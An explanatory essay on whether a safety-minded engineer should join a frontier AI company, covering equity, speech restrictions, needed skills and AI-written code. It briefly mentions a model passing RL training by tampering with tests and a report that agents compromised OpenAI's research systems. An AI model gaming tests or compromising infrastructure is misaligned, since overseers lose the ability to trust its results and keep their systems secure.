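Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that Anthropic's employees had to stay six months before any equity vested, and he left after four. Others who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Their timing is consistent with equity delaying departures, though people who stay for years also have longer to find something to object to. Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, so he kept a financial stake in the industry after giving up his Anthropic equity.

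The sums have since become very large. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and closed the day with a market value of about $1.76 trillion. By 28 November that had fallen to close to $1 trillion. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the first close would have lost more than $400,000 in nine days. Such an employee has a financial reason to dislike a delayed model or a strict new law, whatever she thinks of its merits.

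The sale may also make it easier for some people to leave. Shultz (2026) wrote in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that it had made millionaires and billionaires of a number of employees who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. People that rich don't need the salary, and once they can sell their shares, they don't need to care much about the price. A new hire would have missed most of this windfall but would still have to wait for shares to vest.

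Carlsmith intended to live so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic and comfortably watch its equity and other AI shares lose value. He pointed out that anyone who owns AI stocks has a similar conflict of interest, but an employee with influence over safety decisions can act on it much more directly. He still expected some risk of distorted incentives. Our engineer could go a little further and sell her shares as they vest, as far as the company's rules allow. This would reduce her stake in the company's success, but she would still have a reason to stay until the next shares vest.

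### Changes of role

Our engineer might plan to transfer to the safety team once she has the skills. She can move only if that team has an opening and her own team lets her go. Getting better at making training faster helps qualify her for the transfer, but it also means the company loses more by moving her, which gives her manager a reason to resist.

People who are hired for safety can lose their roles too. In July 2023, OpenAI set up Leike and Sutskever's team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. After the two left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into other research groups. Some may have continued to do useful safety work there, but they no longer had a team whose stated purpose was safety.

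80,000 Hours has warned applicants to watch for companies steering them towards other roles. A person can also decide beforehand which roles she would accept. Carlsmith listed other work he might do at Anthropic if his first role didn't suit him, such as studying model welfare, the automation of alignment research and how AI could cause harm. None of it was ordinary capabilities work. Our engineer isn't starting in a safety role, so she would do better to set a date for applying elsewhere if her transfer hasn't come through.

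### What employees can say

Much of the value of having worried people inside a company comes from what they can tell people outside it. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, the company began releasing former employees from the promise.

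Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. In a footnote, Carlsmith called this bad and said that the company had stopped using them and no longer enforced the old ones. He thought an earlier public comment on Anthropic's behalf had been misleading, though its author had since clarified it.

Agreements that restrict what former employees can say affect people deciding whether to join. Before mid-2024, an applicant might reasonably have taken former employees' silence as a good sign, when some of them had signed away the right to speak. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to stop enforcing these agreements over risk-related concerns and to let staff raise such concerns anonymously.

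Some employees now speak freely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly to Coxon's resignation that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). However, Hubinger is senior and well known, while the researcher Mills quoted on whether humans could keep control of smarter models spoke anonymously.

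Informal limits on speech may matter more than contracts for someone who stays. Carlsmith expected social pressure, extra scrutiny of what he said about AI, and being too busy to write. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for writing about his work there. He could publish anything else if he made clear that he was speaking for himself, and he would keep the communications staff informally updated on his AI-related writing. If he could no longer write as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. A junior engineer is unlikely to get individual terms, but she can ask to see the exit agreement before signing her contract.

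### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how its Claude models should think and behave. He thought this might be the best way he could help, though he wasn't confident. He had written about frontier AI for years from a distance and wanted to see how a company builds it. He expected to learn "a ton" even if he didn't stay.

He took seriously the objection that this document can't do much about the worst risks because the most dangerous models won't follow it. He replied that a model could also cause a catastrophe by following badly chosen instructions, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. He also expected the document's content to affect how well a company can train a model to follow it. He thought the content would matter for other dangers too, such as people using AI to seize power.

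A broader objection is that Anthropic may do more harm than good, and that nobody should work for such a company. Carlsmith thought it probably did more good. A frontier AI company can study the newest models and publish the results, set standards for its industry and give credible warnings. But he was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing these things at a heavy commercial cost.

In any case, he did not think the company's overall effect settled the question. By default, an employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, but her own work may counteract it. Carlsmith and Anthropic's safety researchers can use this defence. Our engineer can't use it for the job she has been offered, because making training faster furthers what the company is already doing.

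Some people want to concentrate on restraining AI development and think they can do that better from outside AI companies. Carlsmith wants restraint too, but he pointed out that a pause mostly provides time for safety research, which someone then has to do. He also thought that employees could help bring about restraint, for example by getting their company to share evidence of danger or support regulation.

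He cautioned against taking much reassurance from his move. He put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and thought that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. In his view, the only viable justification for trying is that someone else might do it anyway.

One commenter on the EA Forum found Carlsmith's post incredible, saying that it read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections and answers differently. The first commenter answered that he had ignored an obvious option, opposing the companies by working for an international treaty. Carlsmith had said that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that. So his post answers the general objections better than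 it answers the one about working for a treaty.

### Safety researchers at one company

Carlsmith had the least to say about the objection that Anthropic already employs too much of the safety community's talent. People who work in one place may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise their employer, and if Anthropic goes wrong, so does much of the field. They might also do more good spread across governments, nonprofits and other companies. Carlsmith thought the concern was real and accepted that he was adding to the problem, though he saw some benefit in having more colleagues with the same focus.

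Resignations from other companies have also brought researchers to Anthropic. Leike joined within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Coxon made the same move later. Each may have had good reasons, since a researcher who no longer trusts one company will naturally look for the most careful of its competitors. But the company they leave has fewer people who will object to its decisions.

The concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic also makes it harder to judge whether the company does good. Carlsmith felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic, but he added that this thought experiment is misleading unless one also imagines what all its employees would be doing instead. If several hundred safety researchers would otherwise be at OpenAI, in government or at nonprofits, the world without Anthropic looks better than it does if they disappear.

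### Holden Karnofsky's case for working inside

Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, made a more confident case when he spoke to Wiblin in July 2025, about half a year after joining Anthropic. He rejected the common picture of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer a general slowdown but each company races because the others do. He agreed that if this picture were right, racing would make a company part of the problem. But he thought too many people building AI didn't believe in the risks, or didn't care about them, and would race whatever anyone else did. He thought they would celebrate if Anthropic dropped out, and would find it easier to hire.

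He expected that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies and capabilities work, progress would slow slightly because fewer people would be working on capabilities. He would welcome the slowdown, other things equal, but he thought the overall result would be bad because the remaining companies would care less about safety.

He thought they would lose the chance to make safety measures easier for companies to adopt. He compared this to Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Campaigners had achieved little by trying to turn people vegan, but did much better when they asked companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, which cost the companies little. He guessed that companies had kept about half of those pledges, or perhaps more. A competitive AI company can likewise find safety measures that don't make it lose the race, and its competitors may then copy them. He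 accepted that this improves the situation without making it good, and that getting the risk really low would take government policy.

Events have slightly weakened Karnofsky's premise that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma. In November 2026, Mills reported that Altman had praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and that Dario Amodei had published an essay about pacing the frontier. If these leaders mean what they say, the race looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. But a company gives up very little by publicly supporting limits until someone imposes them.

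Karnofsky himself raised his marriage to Anthropic's president and the financial stake it gives him, and said they affected his choice of job. A nonprofit's great advantage is its neutrality, and nobody would have seen him as neutral wherever he worked. He did not think that everyone who cares about AI safety should join Anthropic. Our engineer has no such ties, so she could lose her independence by joining an AI company.

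His argument could also make it harder for her to notice drift. If the world benefits when a careful company stays competitive, then speeding up its training is useful in itself, and she never has to move to safety research. She might be right about this, but she took the job believing that the work did harm and that what she learned would make up for it. If she changes her mind about the harm after two years of good pay, she should ask someone outside the company to check her reasoning.

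### Is the movement too close to the industry?

Connor Williams took the opposing view in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), published the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Williams argued that effective altruism is now too entangled with the AI companies, and too willing to let AI inherit the future, to be the movement that stops those companies. Williams wants humanists to lead instead.

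Many of Anthropic's early staff came from effective altruism, and Karnofsky joined from one of the movement's main funders. If Anthropic's newly rich employees give generously to the movement's charities, those charities will also come to depend on the company's share price. An adviser whose income comes from such donations may find it harder to tell people not to work at Anthropic, even if no donor asks for anything.

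It is less clear that these ties have kept people quiet. As the share sale approached, some prominent figures in AI safety publicly broke with Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler was speaking of the safety community, which overlaps with effective altruism but is distinct from it. An engineer who asks friends to tell her when she is drifting should include some who have no financial stake in her employer.

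## What expertise does safety research need, and where can it be learned?

Our engineer's best reason to take the job is that it would teach her things she couldn't learn elsewhere. To justify taking it, a year at the lab has to make her more useful to AI safety than a year at an ordinary AI firm would, by enough to outweigh the harm of speeding up AI. Whether it does depends on what she wants to research afterwards, because work on frontier models involves several kinds of expertise and few safety projects need all of them.

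### The parts of the expertise

The most widely taught part of this expertise is general software engineering: writing programs that other people can understand, test and change. A researcher can throw away the script for a single experiment, but many people use a company's training code, so its engineers must be able to find and fix faults in code they didn't write without breaking anything else.

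Training a model across many machines is harder to practise. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chips also store a correction and some running averages for each weight. A model with 70 billion weights then needs about 1.1 terabytes, or at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Engineers can give each group of chips its own copy of the model and different data, or split the model across chips. Either way, the chips have to exchange numbers constantly, and a poor arrangement leaves expensive hardware idle. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure about every four and a half hours, so engineers have to save their progress often and restart quickly. The job our engineer has been offered would mostly teach her this kind of work.

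Other engineers prepare the pre-training data. They gather text and code, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to include. They also try to remove questions from published tests, because a model that has seen the answers can score well regardless of its ability. Nobody can read all of this text, so the engineers need to be good at writing filters and checking samples of the text that passes them.

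Reinforcement learning after pre-training requires tasks, a way to grade the model's attempts, and the ability to notice when training is going wrong. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task and two pass the tests. One common method gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 and subtracts the average, 0.25, so training reinforces each success by 0.75 and discourages each failure by 0.25. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. The engineer therefore has to find tasks that the model passes only some of the time. She also has to notice when the model passes by tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem.

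Researchers in every area need to design experiments and repeat them quickly. Much of this skill is knowing when a result is only noise. Suppose a model answers 50% of 400 questions correctly, and a modified version answers 53% of another 400. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

A gap of three points could easily be luck. The researcher would need about 5,000 questions per version to reduce the standard error to one point.

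The last part of this expertise is judging which small-scale results will hold at large scale. Companies test ideas on small models because a full training run costs too much to repeat. They measure how far the error is above some minimum and extend the trend to larger amounts of compute, *C*. Suppose this excess error is *C*^−0.05 for recipe A and 1.2*C*^−0.07 for recipe B, where *C* = 1 is the smallest experiment. A has the lower error in that experiment (1 against 1.2) and still does with 100 times the compute (0.79 against 0.87). The two are equal at about 9,100 times the compute, and at a million times B has the lower error (0.46 against 0.50). Someone who chose the recipe that did better in the small experiments would therefore train the large model with the wrong one.

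Safety results can fail in the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which AI agents looked for ways a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, but their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products.

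### Which research needs which parts

The table gives a rough division. *Evaluations* are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. *Scalable oversight* means using AI to help people judge AI work that they couldn't check alone.

| Safety research | What it relies on most | Main obstacle outside a frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematics and the theory of machine learning | Little |
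| Interpretability | Software engineering, quick experiments | Outsiders can open up only models whose weights are public |
| Evaluations | Software engineering, experiment design | Access to unreleased models |
| Scalable oversight | Reinforcement learning, quick experiments, judging scale | Strong models and compute |
| Filtering dangerous material from training data | Pre-training data, training across many machines, judging scale | The cost of training models from scratch |
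| Safety measures in a company's products | Software engineering, reinforcement learning, judging scale | No equivalent outside |

Theory is the clearest exception. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo wrote that theoretical work seems to require exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and good philosophical intuitions. Two years of making training software faster would add little to any of these. Ngo also thought interpretability was much easier than scalable oversight to do outside the companies. If our engineer wants to study the insides of small public models, the frontier job would be worth more than a job elsewhere only if it taught her a lot of general engineering. The frontier job has the largest advantage for someone who wants to change how a company trains its models.

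### What employers have asked for

In 2021 Andy Jones of Anthropic published an appeal for engineers. He wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting the company's safety work, and that other safety organisations had told him the same. Jones thought that models like GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, might already have some of the problems of future, more dangerous systems, so researchers could run experiments where they had previously relied on argument. Those experiments ran on hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code. Even a prototype took serious engineering, so a researcher could no longer sketch one and leave an engineer to tidy it up.

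Jones urged readers to apply at once if they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine learning library such as PyTorch or fix a serious bug in it. He welcomed experience with distributed systems but did not require it, and he said every engineer then at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before moving into AI safety. He also asked people for their thoughts on AI and the future, and wanted a considered answer.

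The test is relevant to the dispute over capabilities jobs because people can pass it without having held one. PyTorch's code is public, and a person can learn to improve it at an ordinary software company or at home. Even the employer that was complaining of a shortage wasn't asking applicants to have already trained a frontier model. Jones was recruiting, which gave him a reason to make the jobs sound accessible, but he also had to work with whoever was hired.

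Employers have since come to expect more research skill. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, reported in 2024 that safety teams at the largest companies mostly wanted "iterators", people who run experiments quickly within an existing line of research. The smallest technical organisations wanted iterators too, and preferred them to machine learning engineers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical teams still preferred iterators, but interviewees most often mentioned a lack of senior people to supervise juniors. Organisations were therefore hiring people who could work almost alone from the start. Interviewees wanted candidates who could find their way around a large codebase and judge whether code had to last. They said research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones, was the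 hardest quality to teach. These were impressions from a small, chosen group, not a count of vacancies.

The interviews also distinguished two kinds of safety work at frontier AI companies. Researchers try out new ideas, and implementers put them into models that customers use, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. MATS concluded that people can't study implementation outside the companies, and that it takes senior engineering skills. The companies fill implementation jobs mostly with their own engineers. This is the best evidence for our engineer's plan, since the job she has been offered would put her among the people they choose from. The job would also tie her plan to that company or a very similar one.

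MATS's own admissions give a more exact picture of what a research career rewards. For experimental work in summer 2026, MATS scored applicants with the formula

score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills,

where half of the technical score was for machine learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. Machine learning engineering therefore made up 17.5% of the total and software engineering 10.5%. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was far from the projects she had chosen. An engineer with perfect marks for everything, but with research experience in a distant field, could get 80%. Without any research experience she could get only 50%, however much she knew about training large models. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places.

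Anthropic's fellowship for safety research has less demanding formal requirements. Applicants must be fluent in Python, but Anthropic lists experience with machine learning research and its software tools only as something strong candidates may have.

### Where people can learn it

Frontier AI companies teach the widest range of these skills, and few other places let an engineer work on very large training runs. Ordinary AI firms can teach software engineering, data preparation and how to adapt existing models, and some train models across many machines on a smaller scale. One MATS alumnus, who had left a job as a machine learning engineer, thought they would plausibly have learned more engineering by staying, because the job's technical problems were harder, while the fellowship moved faster and at a higher level. This is one person's guess, but it makes sense because a fellowship exists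 to produce research, so its fellows have little reason to spend a month on a fault deep in the software.

A doctorate gives a person several years to practise choosing research questions, a skill employers now say they lack, but it doesn't necessarily teach machine learning. Twelve of the 26 people on a recent course in AI safety engineering had or were working towards a doctorate, some in subjects such as epidemiology and particle physics, and the group rated its initial skill in reinforcement learning at 3 out of 10. Government institutes and nonprofits mostly offer experience in evaluations and other research that doesn't involve building a frontier model. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a library for writing evaluations, so people can practise with it before they apply for a government job.

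ARENA, a London program that teaches machine learning for safety work, ran that course. In May and June 2026 its students spent up to five weeks on neural network basics, interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations and a project of their own. ARENA asked them to rate themselves out of 10 on the same skills before and after the course.

| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Using PyTorch | 4.3 | 7.0 |
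| Building a small transformer | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| Training an agent with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Adding RLHF to existing PPO code | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| Designing an evaluation | 5.0 | 8.1 |

These are large gains for five weeks, but ARENA did not test anybody and had no comparison group. The students guessed they would have needed nearly ten weeks to learn the material alone. One said the course's main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, rather than speed. Several wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation good, including how to tell a real difference from a chance one.

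The job results show less, because all six students with full-time safety jobs lined up had their offers before the course began. Another six were in the middle of applications, two of which came directly from attending the course. ARENA had admitted about one applicant in twenty and preferred people likely to go into safety, so many of the students would probably have entered the field without the course.

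MATS has followed its alumni for longer. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes answered a MATS survey, 46% of possible respondents. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently and 1.4% were working on capabilities. People who had left the field may have been less likely to reply. In an advertisement for its summer 2026 programme, MATS said that about 80% of all its alumni were working in AI safety or security.

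It is unclear how much of this success comes from skill. In a 2025 survey of 123 alumni who volunteered to take part, 32 said MATS had helped them by improving their research or technical skills, 30 credited a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Skill was the most common single answer, so MATS's conclusion that connections and credentials mattered most holds only if the other three are added together. Someone who learned the same things alone would miss much of what alumni say got them hired.

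Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. According to Anthropic, over 65% have published work from it, and over 35% of past cohorts went on to full-time safety jobs at the company. Fellows don't need a doctorate or earlier machine learning experience. A safety team has turned our engineer down once. The fellowship may be a better second attempt than the capabilities job, because mentors on safety teams would see her do the work she wants to be hired for. She should check which track she is applying to, though. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks for AI safety, reinforcement learning, and machine learning systems and performance.

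None of ARENA's four taught weeks focuses on training across many machines or on pre-training data, and a course could hardly provide a cluster of thousands of chips. As a partial remedy, MATS's interviewees suggested that fellowships give people a shared cluster and a large model codebase to work on together. That would teach them to work like engineers at a company, though on a much smaller scale.

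### Skill and access

Lab employees are effective partly because they have access to unreleased models, compute and unpublished methods. This access depends on employment rather than skill, and employees have it from their first week.

Even a frontier AI company's fellowship may not provide this access. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* tells students that fellows will mainly use public models and interfaces, though they also get mentors and about $15,000 a month for compute.

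MATS fellows now have far smaller budgets than researchers at OpenAI. A fellow gets $12,000 of compute for twelve weeks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 a day of AI agents' output by mid-August, at the prices customers pay. At that rate, an OpenAI researcher would use up the fellow's budget in 20 working days, not counting any compute for training models. Someone in the heaviest tenth of users, at over $7,000 a day, would use it up in less than two.

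People who leave an AI company keep their skills but lose their access. If our engineer moves to the company's safety team, she keeps both. If she goes to a nonprofit, she will still know how to organise a large training run, but the nonprofit may never do one. She will also remember unpublished methods, but she may not be free to use or discuss them. These methods also go out of date. Some teams at frontier AI companies told MATS that their way of working had completely changed in three years.

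So a year at an AI company is worth much more to someone who will do safety work inside one. An outsider benefits mainly from the skills that still work at small scale, and she can learn most of those elsewhere. The main exception is judgment about scale, which could help her decide which of her small experiments deserve a company's attention. Some outsiders also get partial access. METR got three months inside Anthropic without joining it, and outsiders with that kind of arrangement can make good use of frontier experience.

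### When AI writes most of the code

Jones's test relied on a person writing the code. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that Google's share had reached three quarters by April, and that engineers approved the results. An applicant could now ask an agent to write the change to PyTorch, so she would show more skill by explaining why the agent's first attempt was wrong.

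This change directly affects our engineer's offer. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass a set of checks. Anthropic's best model made the code about three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The task is small and has a fixed goal, and it leaves out problems that arise on a cluster of thousands of machines. But it is close to what the engineer would be paid to do, and she would spend two years learning that work while the price of the skill falls.

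Troubleshooting has become easier too. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Staff say agents are very good at fixing such problems. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team dropped its sessions to work on improving its systems in other ways. But people still have to steer the agents. More than half of the agents' successes over six months on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

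Checking and choosing are increasingly the scarce skills. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet. Agents made programmers more productive, but the gain in finished software was smaller. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues estimated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

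Experience seems to matter more as a result. MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers notice and correct an agent's badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and end up with programs that need rewriting. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that the company hires more very experienced people than before because "the returns on intuition are much greater". The headline overstates the change, since Anthropic has reduced the share of junior technical posts but not eliminated them.

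Research judgment may not stay scarce for long. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the models' answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. These figures show the models' judgment improving quickly, but not that it is better than a human's overall, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly.

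People have usually acquired this judgment by doing the work that agents now do. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. One said that people hunting for a bug by hand learn how the system works by reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant. Others said that they were learning faster than ever. The answers were not anonymous and keen users may have been more likely to reply, so the worries are perhaps stronger evidence than the praise.

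Two of Anthropic's fellows tested this worry by giving participants 35 minutes for a coding task. Only one group had an AI assistant, which could produce the correct code on request. Both groups then took a 25-minute quiz without AI, which included finding errors in code. ITPro's *‘Not a shortcut to competence’* reports the fellows' conclusion that AI could inhibit skill formation. But the experiment covered barely an hour of learning, and an engineer with two years to learn can choose to do some tasks without AI, as several of Anthropic's employees do.

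Agents have also made securing research infrastructure more important to safety. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. It temporarily shut down the service that ran their training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Securing those systems required knowing how they worked, and an engineer with two years' experience in training software would be well placed to help. The need to secure such systems is a better argument for the skills her job offer involves than the need for faster code.

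MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and most of the technical organisations expected people who open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how accurate the similar 2024 report had proved, MATS replied that it had not formally checked, but that the report's categories still seemed sound. Our engineer can get more specific information by asking what a junior member of the team did last week. If a senior colleague went through the agents' changes with him and explained what was wrong with them, she would probably learn the judgment that safety teams want, but if he approved the changes alone, two years there might teach her much less than she would expect from the company's reputation.

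## Did the advice leave safety researchers short of expertise?

It may have done so to some extent, but nobody has measured the effect. The best-documented shortage, of engineers in 2021, probably had other main causes. The claim is that warnings against capabilities jobs kept concerned people out of frontier AI companies, and that safety research lacks frontier-relevant expertise as a result. For this to be right, five things have to be true:

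- People who might have gone into safety research heard the warnings.
- Enough of them acted on what they heard.
- They would otherwise have gained the expertise and taken it to safety research.
- Safety research is short of that expertise.
- Other causes don't explain the shortage.

There is fairly good evidence that people heard the warnings and that employers can't find everyone they want to hire. There are only anecdotes about how many people acted on the warnings, and almost no evidence about what those people would otherwise have learned.

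### Who heard the warnings

80,000 Hours has a large audience. It held nearly 5,400 advising calls from 2020 to 2024, and its website had 6.6 million visits in 2024. In that year's EA Survey, 59% of respondents said it was important in getting them involved in effective altruism, more than named anything else. In 80,000 Hours' own 2022 user survey, 61% said it had influenced their careers more than any other effective altruist resource. The share is probably lower among effective altruists in general, because people are more likely to answer a career adviser's survey if it has helped them.

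None of this shows how many people heard a warning. The average visit to the website lasted less than a minute and a half, too short to read the review of frontier AI companies. Until August 2024, the review was fairly encouraging about junior jobs anyway. The sharper warnings came from the forums. In the 2022 survey, 64% of respondents said the EA Forum had influenced them, but that doesn't show in which direction.

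Better evidence comes from AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024). AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, recruiting them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum and offering a $40 donation for each eligible response. It asked whether they agreed with various statements, and later whether they thought the alignment community did. The researchers generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities. They also generally disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, but they expected other researchers to see the two as incompatible.

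So these researchers tended to believe there was a taboo, though most of them didn't share it. The forum warnings are a likely source of that belief. The belief is good evidence that the message had spread by 2024, at least among people who read the forums.

### Whether people acted on them

A newcomer who expects safety researchers to disapprove of a capabilities job may turn one down, even if most wouldn't mind. On the other hand, AE Studio found that more than 60% of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. So many of them were worried about acceleration but still willing to do research that might contribute to it.

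The survey's questions were about research, though, not jobs. Someone can approve of an interpretability paper that might help capabilities researchers and still think our engineer should refuse her offer. AE Studio also surveyed people who were already in the field, most of them under 30, so the survey would have missed anyone the warnings had kept from entering it.

Two of the eleven experts in 80,000 Hours' anonymous survey came close to making the claim. One wrote that effective altruists were often told to work only on "purer areas of safety". The expert thought this was a mistake because a complete solution would also need research that overlaps with capabilities, such as amplification, in which people use AI systems to help supervise more capable ones. The other thought effective altruists worried too much about speeding up capabilities, given how little one engineer usually adds.

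Both experts knew the field well and were describing advice that people were hearing in about 2023. But the first was writing about research topics, not engineering jobs, and neither described anyone who had missed out on skills. The job-hunter and the prospective PhD student on the forums did hesitate because of the warnings, but four accounts can't show how common that was.

Surveys of former fellows don't settle the question either. Only one of the alumni counted in MATS's 2024 survey worked on capabilities, and two more later said they did too. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment work, and the third worked with start-ups meant to improve AI safety. The warnings may have kept other alumni away from capabilities work, but MATS chooses people who want to do safety research, so most would probably have avoided those jobs without any warning.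 Nobody has studied a similar group who never heard the warnings, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

### Advice to join the companies

People were also hearing advice to work at AI labs. In 2022 the head of the 80,000 Hours job board wanted some readers to take capabilities jobs to build career capital. Ellen complained to the organisation in 2023 that it listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, and later added that some of them looked more like policy lobbying or engineering support. Until August 2024, a software engineer who followed 80,000 Hours was probably at least as likely to feel encouraged to join an AI company as to feel discouraged.

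80,000 Hours' data on its results can't show which effect was larger. The organisation knows of 142 people who found a job or another opportunity through its job board in 2024. Its *Half-year update* adds about 181 placements from a survey of 91 organisations. Among the 45 organisations with usable answers, applicants from the board made up about a fifth of the top candidates. These totals cover many causes and employers, so they don't show how many people went to frontier AI companies or how many of those took capabilities jobs.

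80,000 Hours also publishes stories of people who changed careers because of it, including Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda. MATS has named both as examples of the fast experimental researchers that companies' safety teams want most. Their stories suggest that the organisation did not steer everyone away from practical work on AI. But it has no similar list of people who read its advice and turned down a job, and such people would have little reason to get in touch.

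The founding of Anthropic is a clearer counterexample. Its founders were worried about AI and had helped build GPT-3, then among the most capable models in the world. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, who are listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, were both engineers, and both co-founded the company. So at least some concerned people were gaining expertise relevant to frontier AI before 2021, and they took it to an organisation that did a lot of safety research. By 2025, Carlsmith was worried that Anthropic had attracted too many of the field's researchers, which would be unlikely if most of them were avoiding frontier AI companies. The founders were unusual, however, and Anthropic's critics would say that its history shows why the warnings were needed.

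### What people would otherwise have learned

Many of the people who heard the warnings may have lost no expertise by not applying to AI labs, because the labs wouldn't have hired them. MATS followed the scholars who had extended their fellowships in spring 2024. They had already got through a competitive selection, and most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. By December 2024, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were working towards a doctorate, 6% were building skills in industry outside AI safety and 17% had no job.

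Anthropic's early hiring also suggests that people could learn machine learning later. Jones looked into the backgrounds of 24 of its technical staff and found that 12 had doctorates, nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None had a doctorate in machine learning, although the company had since hired two people who did. Jones thought that applicants who already knew linear algebra, probability and multivariable calculus would need the equivalent of a few months' full-time study before their knowledge of machine learning stopped holding them back. On that estimate, a good engineer who avoided the subject in 2019 because of a forum post could have caught up by the time Anthropic was advertising jobs in 2021.

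The claim that the advice left safety researchers short of expertise seems most plausible for experience in training very large models, which few places offer. If the warnings led an engineer to refuse a job that would have given her this experience, she probably didn't get it anywhere else.

Even then, safety research lost something only if she would later have moved into it. That move is possible, since companies recruit from their own engineers when they need people to build safety measures into products. No one knows how many capabilities engineers make the move, or how many planned to and never did.

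### What safety employers are short of

In early 2024 MATS interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts for half an hour to two hours each, and promised them anonymity. The resulting report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), found that safety teams at the frontier AI companies had many more experiments to run than people to run them. Virtually every job there required very good software skills, because the codebases were so large that many developers would be lost in them. Many interviewees said they wanted about 50 more people to run experiments, 10 to manage them and one or two with original research ideas.

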